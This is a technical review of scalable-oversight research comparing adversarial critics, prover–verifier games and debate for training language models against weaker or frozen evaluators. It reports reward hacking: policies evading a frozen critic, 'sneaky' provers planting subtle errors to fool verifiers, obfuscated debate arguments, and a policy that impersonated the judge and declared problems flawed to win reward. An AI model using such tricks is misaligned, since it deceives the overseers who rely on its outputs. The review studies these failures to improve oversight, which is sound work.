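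These numbers don't support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the frozen critic inflated precision without a genuine improvement in factual accuracy. The policy trained with the frozen critic wrote 8.31 fewer wrong claims and 1.85 fewer correct ones than the untrained model. Leaving out claims at random would have kept precision at 0.619. This policy made fewer false statements than any other in the table. It became much more truthful by Evans and colleagues' definition, but also less informative.

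Co-training added 4.88 claims to this, of which 3.81, or 78%, were correct. If one wrong claim does more harm than 3.6 correct ones do good, the frozen critic produced the better policy. A measure that rewards quantity also depends on how correct claims are weighed against errors. Amatya and colleagues use F1@K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims and gives no further credit for supported claims beyond K. With K = 20, their value for biographies, the averages above give 0.899 for the co-trained critic's policy and 0.856 for the frozen critic's. With K = 15, the frozen critic's policy scores higher, at 0.904 to 0.899.

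RLAC's formal goal is a biography without errors, and the policy trained with the frozen critic may have met it more often. If errors were independent, about 1.6% of that policy's biographies would be error-free, compared with 0.5% for the policy trained with the co-trained critic. Wu and colleagues don't report the actual shares. Their objection to the frozen critic would also apply to their own result with the larger model, where RLAC produced fewer correct facts than FactTune-FS as well as fewer wrong ones.

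Some of the additional correct facts may also repeat others. An appendix to the paper shows how one sentence about the Hong Kong singer and actor Aaron Kwok could yield seven atomic facts, including that he is a singer, that he is a Hong Kong singer and that he is a renowned Hong Kong singer. A policy that adds more adjectives to each sentence would get a higher count without telling the reader much more.

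The critics' success rates are better evidence for co-training. With the frozen critic, the share of accused claims that turned out to be correct quickly rose to about 0.81. With the co-trained critic, it rose slowly and reached about 0.6 by round 16. Since roughly 82% of all claims were correct by the end, a critic that chose at random would also have accused a correct claim about 82% of the time. The frozen critic had therefore become no better than chance, while the co-trained critic still found an error in 40% of its attempts, about twice the chance rate. (This compares accusations made during training with precision on the test subjects, so it is approximate.)

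Wu and colleagues describe this as the policy learning to evade the frozen critic. It could equally mean that the policy had corrected the errors this critic could detect, and either way the policy had little left to learn from it.

This also suggests why the frozen critic did so much less damage than the frozen reward model in *Cooper*, which made accuracy collapse. A fooled reward model rewards wrong answers, but a critic that does no better than chance still picks random claims to check against Wikipedia, so the average reward equals the share of correct claims. The policy could do more damage by getting the critic to flag correct claims more often than chance, but the figure of 0.81 doesn't suggest that this happened.

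Replacing the verdicts with random ones, by contrast, lowered precision by 0.21, which removed the whole gain. The resulting score of 0.607 is slightly below the untrained model's 0.619, so the policy learned nothing useful from this training, but the difference is weak evidence of harm. Freezing the critic did not lower precision. The gain in precision therefore came from the external check, and co-training mainly affected how much the policy wrote.

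A second experiment, on programming, replaced the claim with a test input and the Wikipedia check with a reference program. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy improved from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the co-trained one, a difference of two problems. When Wu and colleagues used reference programs from a different model, the co-trained version also scored 92.1%. The evidence that the frozen critic's success rate declined is therefore stronger than the evidence that this decline affected the finished policy.

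### The same check as reward and yardstick

The test subjects were new to the policy, but FactScore's Wikipedia lookup both supplied the training rewards and measured the result, so the experiment had no held-out audit. If the lookup accepts certain false claims, such as facts about another person with the same name, training could have made such claims more common, and the test would have counted them as correct. A second checker with different sources, or people checking a sample by hand, would show how much of the gain is real.

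Gaps in Wikipedia cause the opposite error, in which the lookup rejects true claims. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against the subjects' Wikipedia articles, the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The critic gets its reward for any claim that the lookup rejects, whether or not it is true. Suppose a biography has 30 claims, of which 3 are false and 6 are true but missing from Wikipedia. The critic can earn its reward with any of these nine, two thirds of which are true. The policy would then learn to leave out true but less documented facts, and its FactScore would rise as if it had removed errors. A better critic could make this worse, because it would find such claims more reliably.

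The runs were also short. At 4,800 checks per round, the totals work out to 10 rounds for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one, always with the same 120 people. In Cai and colleagues' adversarial mathematics training, the swings began only after about 300 steps. Sixteen rounds may be too few to show whether the critic and the policy would eventually cycle, or whether the frozen critic's precision would fall.

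### Later work, with and without a lookup

An independent test of the biography result would be valuable, because Amatya and colleagues retrained five methods other than RLAC and none substantially outperformed the untrained model on a common set of tests.

Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, did rebuild RLAC, but for a different purpose. Their policy judges people's intentions, feelings, humour and preferences from videos and conversations, where no encyclopedia can settle a dispute. They replaced the Wikipedia check with a frozen copy of the starting model and compared RLAC with seven other methods that use no human labels. The table shows the change in score, in points, for four of the eight:

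| | Intentions | Feelings | Humour | Preferences | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | +2.08 | +2.49 | −2.67 | +2.01 | 4.00 |
| Fixed list of criteria | +0.35 | +0.17 | +1.61 | +11.73 | 4.25 |
| RLAC without Wikipedia | +1.50 | +2.29 | −1.15 | +10.55 | 4.25 |
| Ong and colleagues' own method | +3.23 | +6.07 | +6.35 | +30.66 | 1.00 |

Without an external check, the co-trained critic ranked no better than a frozen judge or a fixed list. This agrees with the result for random verdicts, though the comparison is loose. The tasks differ from biographies, and Ong and colleagues changed the training algorithm and gave the critic fewer examples to keep resource use similar. They were also testing RLAC as a rival to their own method.

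That method updates the evaluator without training it. A frozen model takes two competing answers and writes tests for evidence that would favour one over the other, such as whether a speaker's tone contradicts the words "Nice job". As the policy's answers change, the frozen model writes new tests. In single runs on the preference task, where answers are free text, the score was 77.8 with new tests and 46.6 with fixed ones. On the feelings task, where the policy chooses from a few labels, the scores were 71.7 and 69.4. New tests thus helped more on the task where the answers could change more.

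RLAC relies on its lookup to catch errors that the critic invents. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instead uses one model to propose as many errors in a solution as possible and trains a second to decide which are real and serious. The solution's rejection score is the highest probability that the second model gives to any proposed error, because one serious error is enough to reject a solution. RLAC takes a minimum for the same reason. The second model's training labels come from a version of it that can also see a reference solution. This version judges each proposed error five times, and the error is labelled serious if at least three of the verdicts say so. The final judgement therefore depends on a learned model, but its training labels depend on a reference that the model proposing the errors can't change.

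## Prover–verifier games in grade-school mathematics

In a prover–verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions to problems, and a weaker model (the verifier) learns to predict which are correct. The prover sometimes earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Unlike the critic in RLAC, which only chose which claim a program should check, the verifier scores the whole solution, so its mistakes directly affect the reward. Researchers hope the prover will learn to write solutions that a weaker reader can check, a quality they call *legibility*.

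### Completeness and soundness

Prover–verifier games are based on interactive proofs, a topic in theoretical computer science. A powerful prover that may be lying tries to convince a trustworthy verifier that has little computing power. The verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and *sound* if no prover can convince it of a false one. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. A verifier that accepts "this number isn't prime" only after checking that two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give the number is therefore both complete and sound. A verifier that accepts every claim is complete but not sound.

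*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this setting into a game between two neural networks. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover always argues for "yes", so it helps the verifier when the answer is yes and works against it when the answer is no.

The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". Suppose half of the answers are yes, and the prover's messages lead the verifier to assign "yes" a probability of 90% when the answer is yes and 10% when it is no. The average loss is then about 1.20, compared with 0.69 when the messages carry no information and the verifier always assigns 50%. If both players commit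 at once, they can get stuck at a Nash equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the messages and the prover has no incentive to improve them.

The game works when the verifier moves first. It commits to a rule for accepting evidence, and the prover then responds in whatever way suits it best. When the verifier has chosen its best rule given how the prover will respond, the game is at a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Anil and colleagues proved that in a simplified model, the equilibria led by the verifier are exactly the complete and sound proof systems. The verifier must also commit before it sees the question, since otherwise it could adopt the rule "always say yes" whenever the answer is yes.

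The proof relies on these simplifications. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) relaxes the restriction to deterministic strategies and constructs a problem that has a valid proof system, but for which reaching such an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a valid system.

Anil and colleagues also tried the game on small images of red and blue squares. Each image contained one plus sign, and the verifier could see only part of the image. The prover, which always argued that the plus was blue, learned to send its location when this was true. When it was false, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim. They then froze the verifier and kept training the prover. The verifier still rejected every false claim, and it rejected 99% when they optimised the messages directly. A verifier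 that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. In this simple setting at least, a frozen evaluator could withstand further optimisation because it had learned to check evidence.

### A helpful role and a sneaky one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. In the main runs, the verifier's initial training (pretraining) used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

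One model plays both the *helpful* and the *sneaky* prover. In both roles, it is prompted to write a detailed solution that explains every step. In the sneaky role, it is also prompted to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

Each round starts with the verifier. It sees equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher, with labels from a program that compares each final answer with the answer key. Then the prover trains against the new verifier on a separate set of problems. Let u be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in a batch of attempts at the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is as follows:

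| | The solution fits the role | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| u above zero | u | −u |
| u at or below zero | −1 | −1 |

The helpful role calls for a correct solution and the sneaky role for an incorrect one. Every round therefore uses the answer key both to label the verifier's examples and to determine the prover's reward.

The verifier's training examples are a mixture of solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), explains that wrong solutions that fooled the last verifier become training examples for the next one. The same trick then stops working, and the sneaky prover has to find another. Keeping the older examples should also prevent the cycling seen in GANs. Both models return to their initial weights at the start of each round, so only the data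 carries over. Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by retraining reward models in much the same way.

The choice of reward affected how easily the two roles could be told apart. Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving the verifier's score to every solution that fit its role and a fixed penalty to every other. The two roles then developed different styles, and a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can do well on such data by recognising the sneaky role's style without looking for mistakes. Under the reward in the table, the small model could separate the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly at all in the last.

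### The theorem and its assumptions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the two properties to solutions. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution z to problem x, and let h and s be the helpful and sneaky provers.

Completeness: for every problem x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every possible s and every problem x, if s(x) is incorrect, then v(x, s(x)) = 0

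These properties provably hold if and only if the game is at a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. The proof assumes that the prover is rewarded more for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, more convincing ones are rewarded more.

Much of the argument is a short proof by contradiction. A perfect verifier would make no errors, so the verifier, as leader, must have zero loss at equilibrium. If it would still give some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover could earn a higher reward by submitting that solution, so the game would not be at equilibrium. Similarly, a helpful prover that gave a wrong solution could earn a higher reward by switching to a correct one. The helpful prover's solutions are therefore correct at equilibrium, and zero loss means that the verifier gives them full marks.

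Training a language model departs from the theorem in several ways:

| The theorem assumes | In practice |
|---|---|
| The prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions | A language model samples its answers at random and can represent only some functions |
| The verifier can reach zero loss | A small verifier keeps making mistakes |
| The prover always finds its best reply | Training stops after a limited number of steps |
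| A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't | A fitting solution with a below-average score earns −1, while a misfit with u = 0.3 earns −0.3 |
| The game is at equilibrium | No theorem guarantees that alternating training will get there efficiently |

The second gap is especially serious for soundness. A verifier with a low average loss may still accept certain wrong solutions every time, and training will push the prover toward those solutions. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore distinguish a verifier's average loss from its worst-case loss and argue for reducing the worst-case loss to improve safety.

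The theorem also does not guarantee that the prover's reasoning is legible. It would hold even if the verifier solved every problem itself and ignored the prover's reasoning, which could then be garbled. The prover has an incentive to write clearly only if the verifier is too weak to solve the problems alone.

### Harder attacks and subtler errors

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool them, using three rewards. These attacks generally took more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute could still be fooled by two of the three attacks until round 4. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, though longer attacks might have.

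Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from an equal mix of the current helpful prover's correct and incorrect solutions. Since the mix was always equal, the verifiers didn't improve simply because the prover got more problems right.

The wrong solutions that still fooled the verifier changed as well. An early one, about lemonade sales, speculated about the seller's relatives and then gave a percentage when the question asked for a number of glasses. A solution from round 3 worked out how much paint three rooms needed but made one mistake, calculating 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which rounded up to four gallons instead of three. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the wrong solutions, the worst portion of each remained very poor, but the average rating rose over the rounds. Another round 3 solution still made an obvious error, treating November as having 11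 days.

### What people could check

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. In their main study, 75 people gave 15,983 verdicts, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Over the rounds of the game, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these as well as they judged solutions from the starting model, which solved far fewer problems. The game therefore preserved legibility while the prover's accuracy rose, but it didn't make solutions easier to check than the starting model's.

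Training on correctness alone did much worse on this measure. The prover began to write longer solutions, solving each question in several ways, and its writing eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

The main study left out problems for which a prover's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. It therefore provides little evidence about the easiest and hardest problems.

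The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. People labelled fewer of them correctly in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study with ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue alone could have caused the decline, while learning would have made a real decline look smaller. GPT-4's ratings support the claim that the errors became subtler, but they don't measure how much harder the errors became for people to find.

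### How strong the verifier should be

The game worked only with verifiers in a certain range of sizes:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training; weak provers with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Provers improve and become harder pressed to fool the verifier |
| Equal | Accurate provers with poor legibility; verifier no more robust in later rounds |

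With the smallest verifier, one prover opened its solution with many sentences about introducing "useful notations" and then gave a father's age as 385. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions at all. They suggest that when the verifier is the same size as the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, so the verifier struggles to become robust. This doesn't explain why the solutions were hard to read, but an equally strong verifier may have solved the problems itself, in which case a clear explanation would have added little to the prover's reward.

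Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, and they caution that training might have worked at the extreme verifier sizes with other settings. The range of workable sizes may also shift as provers improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 models that wrote solutions. Verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when stronger models wrote them, and fewer of the stronger models' solutions contained surface errors such as self-contradictions.

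### Rewarding only persuasion

Kirchner and colleagues ran a variant called *iterative Goodharting*, in which the prover has no helpful or sneaky role. The prover's reward is the verifier's score, as in ordinary training against a reward model. Each round continues until the prover's accuracy falls below 20%. The next verifier also trains on correct and incorrect solutions from throughout that round, labeled using the answer key.

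The prover generally took longer to collapse in later rounds. Verifiers with between 3/1,000 and 1/100 of the prover's compute improved most, and some became robust enough that the prover no longer collapsed within 8,000 steps. Larger verifiers also let the prover reach a higher peak accuracy. But verifiers from later rounds weren't always more robust when Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with sneaky provers.

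People's accuracy at judging the solutions didn't change significantly over three rounds. These results come from the same flawed pilot, so they are weak evidence that the variant fails to help people. But the only evidence that it works is the verifier's performance. A verifier can become harder to fool by learning to recognise the prover's latest tricks, which gives the prover no particular reason to write more clearly.

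### The price of legibility

Kirchner and colleagues found that a prover trained in the game solved fewer problems than one trained on correctness alone, a loss they call the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as about 60% and 80%, respectively. The gap may be partly because the model has to use the same text to work out its answer and to explain it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using separate models for solving and explaining, and Kim and Lee tried this.

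They first trained a solver on correctness alone, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They then froze the solver and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters could check. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. In its ordinary role, it must keep the solver's answer. If that answer is wrong, the translator loses points for making the solution more convincing than average.

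| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. This is largely a result of the design, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A translator that explained nothing could also have matched the solver's accuracy. The ordinary game may also have been a weak baseline. Kim and Lee changed several details of the original method, and they point out that their prover had to write its explanation without first working out the problem.

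It is less clear whether the translations are legible, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. In their published example, the problem is to find how many books a library lent over two days, with 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds, the translator's solution calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then states the correct total of 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version goes through the same steps but gives 126 as the total. A reader has to supply the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

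Another remedy is to reward clarity directly. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) removed the final answer from a model's reasoning and asked a second model to infer it, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both answers match. Training on correctness alone lowered sufficiency on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding sufficiency to the reward raised it without reducing accuracy, and the gain remained when they also removed any restatement of the question.

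This tests an explanation's completeness, not its soundness. A clear argument for a wrong answer can pass, since the second model only has to reach the same answer both times. Yu and colleagues' method has no sneaky role to penalise such arguments, but the correctness part of the reward does penalise them.

The trade-off between accuracy and legibility may extend beyond these experiments. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave partial reasoning from 12 open models to much weaker ones and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked near the top for accuracy, produced the most useful reasoning. The comparison covers only problems that all the strong models solved, so it doesn't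 show whether a weaker reader would notice the strong models' mistakes.

### Problems without an answer key

Kirchner and colleagues had a correct answer for every training problem, except possibly some of the 100,000 synthetic problems they added. They note that the method is less suited to subjects where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect, and they suggest that legibility learned in mathematics might carry over to those subjects. They trained on only one kind of problem and didn't test whether it does.

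Later work has extended the labels from whole solutions to single steps. In *SPC* (2025), a sneaky generator replaces a correct step with a flawed one, and a language model then completes the solution many times from each version. The flawed step counts as wrong only if the model never reaches the correct answer from it but does so at least 75% of the time from the original. People no longer need to label steps, but the method still needs a way to recognise a correct final answer.

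Other researchers have used verifiers without training them. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller model accepted 6.1% of them, and 9.1% when the researchers told the prover that the verifier was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defence. These rates come from two sets of instructions, and the prover could not learn from its failures, whereas Kirchner and colleagues trained their prover for thousands of steps to find solutions that a particular verifier would accept.

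An untrained verifier also needs to know enough about the subject. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a frozen verifier challenged a frozen prover's answer over several rounds and then accepted or rejected it. Its verdicts separated reliable from unreliable answers well in chemistry and physics, but were little better than chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions.

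## Debate: a trained opponent before a judge that never changes

Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier in every round, using labels from an answer key. Many questions have no answer key, and retraining a judge without correct labels can teach it the policy's mistakes. Debate keeps the judge fixed and trains an opponent for the policy instead. The opponent looks for errors in the policy's answers, explains them to the judge, and is rewarded when the judge decides against the policy.

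### Rules of the game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two copies of a model. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. After training, users only need the opening answer.

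In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, and a debater with no reply loses, so the judge doesn't hear every argument about every destination.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both debaters may tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium. Training also has to stay near such an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might become honest, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to the next lie, which would be a form of the cycling seen in GANs.

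They supported the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can solve some problems alone, and more if a model supplies a solution for it to check. A debate of many rounds lets the judge settle any problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

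Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, which is one too many. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob picks a half whose count is wrong. She splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to check only that Alice's counts add up at each round and whether that last number is prime. Doubling the range would add only one round.

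The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation this takes, and that the judge makes no mistake on the last step.

### Why the judge stays fixed

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. They first trained a small network to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, then froze it and used it as the judge. The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in total. Training the judge together with the debaters would have undermined the test, because that training requires the true answers and debate is supposed to work without them.

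The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw random pixels. When debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of games. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so the liar could search for the judge's errors directly. Most of its successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only the pixels in the digit, so an honest debater couldn't show an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

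A revealed pixel is always genuine, so it works as a small external check. Human judges also bring their own beliefs. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, and a judge that never changes can be misled in the same way in every debate. Irving and colleagues expected human judging to be too expensive for most of training, and suggested that a model could learn to predict people's verdicts.

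### Flaws that nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They countered several dishonest tricks by changing the rules. For example, dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. But they found no fix for the *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake.

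In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, to illustrate the problem. An honest debater can show with a standard test that the number isn't prime, without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these two claims is false, but the honest debater can't be expected to say which, because anyone who could do so reliably could also factor the number.

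The judge can't rule against whoever makes a long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 20 at random finds the error 2% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as in an honest argument. In the physics debates, the dishonest side could build long arguments with errors that were hard to find for every question studied. It repeatedly chose a relevant claim that had about a 50% chance of being true even if the overall answer was wrong, and argued that this claim supported the answer.

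This undermines the complexity result in practice, since real debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could then be trusted only for claims that the honest debater has the resources to verify. A dispute about one date is short enough to settle, but a claim about what caused a war or a recession may depend on hundreds of steps.

### The prover–estimator reply

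*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she can't find an error in his numbers, Bob wins.

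In the RSA example, Bob might give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50%, because he knows they can't both be true. Alice then has to say which probability is too low. She can't do this reliably without factoring the number, so an argument that confuses both sides no longer helps her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win if it has a suitable way of breaking up the problem. This result requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the conclusion. They also proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's.

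A chain of 100 claims that must all be true is unstable. If Bob lowers each probability from 100% to 99% and the claims are independent, the probability of the whole chain falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An argument that needs only 60 of 100 independent claims would hardly change. Without stability, the protocol may reject true conclusions, but the guarantee against accepting false ones still holds. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

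The proof also bears on whether an opponent should keep changing. It constructs the estimator by repeated play against a particular prover, so its guarantee doesn't cover that estimator if the prover later changes. This means the prover has to commit first and the estimator has to respond, whereas in the prover–verifier games of Anil and colleagues the verifier had to commit first.

The theorem assumes reliable human judgement on the smallest claims, and it doesn't show that ordinary training will find the winning strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou were the first to train language models in this game from start to finish. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still describe the outcome as misaligned incentives.

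### Debate training at Google DeepMind

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a simpler game to train a much more capable model. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with half used for training and half for testing. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The policy initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

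One model played both roles under different instructions, writing a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. Each role could reason privately before writing, but the judge saw only the finished solution and critique. The judge then gave eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six favoured Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. Bob had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess.

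The rewards in these debates never depended on the answer key, so accuracy was a held-out audit. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

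A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose again that 60 of 100 answers are true, and the judge accepts 54 of these and 8 of the 40 false ones. Its MCC is 0.71. If training makes the false answers more persuasive and the judge accepts 32 of them instead of 8, its MCC falls to 0.14.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a single-player version, in which the same judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training on the answer key:

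| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge, no opponent | 72.6% | 3 |
| Frozen judge after a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate gained 2.11 points over the single-player version, and the run with the answer key gained 4.67, so debate recovered 45% of the gap. This percentage is sensitive to the answer-key result, which comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the share would have been 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

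Comparing the two versions only at their peak accuracy understates the benefit of debate, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there. After the peak in the single-player version, reward kept rising while accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and MCC held up for much longer.

### What the single player learned

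Without an opponent, Alice learned to write comments that looked as if they came from the judge or from Bob. Such comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but she didn't impersonate the judge or Bob.

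These tricks don't depend on the particular problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the policy trained on the answer key overfitted, doing much better on the training problems than on new ones. Reward from the judge carried over to new problems more easily. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses whatever the question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn to fool the judge on every problem by training on a few where the judge is easy to fool.

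Two other changes to the single-player version failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking. Asking Alice to number her steps and keep them short lowered her peak accuracy and made her accuracy fall faster afterward.

A weaker judge benefited from a longer debate. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Bob now often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply to the critique, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's with a single critique. The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge.

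They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training she did, and she sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But solving the problem was an easier way to win, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as without the instruction. The same thing happened in the single-player version, so the reward overrode the prompt even without an opponent. Prompting is a mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead through training might not stop as easily.

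### Does the critic have to keep learning?

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used critics that they didn't train. The results were similar to or worse than those of the single-player version, and they concluded that training Bob along with Alice is essential. The evidence for this is thin, because they give no figures and the frozen critics were models accessed through a commercial interface, which may have differed from the trained Bob in other ways.

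A different method gave a different answer. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), a team at the research group Arcadia Alignment chose among ready-made arguments instead of training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. The team then applied best-of-n sampling to this pool. If r is a solution's rank among the N in the pool, with N for the best, its chance of selection is

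(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected. Critiques are selected the same way, except that those giving Alice the lowest scores win. Researchers can therefore increase the pressure on either side separately.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the selected solutions less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in the main comparison and couldn't rule out a small benefit.

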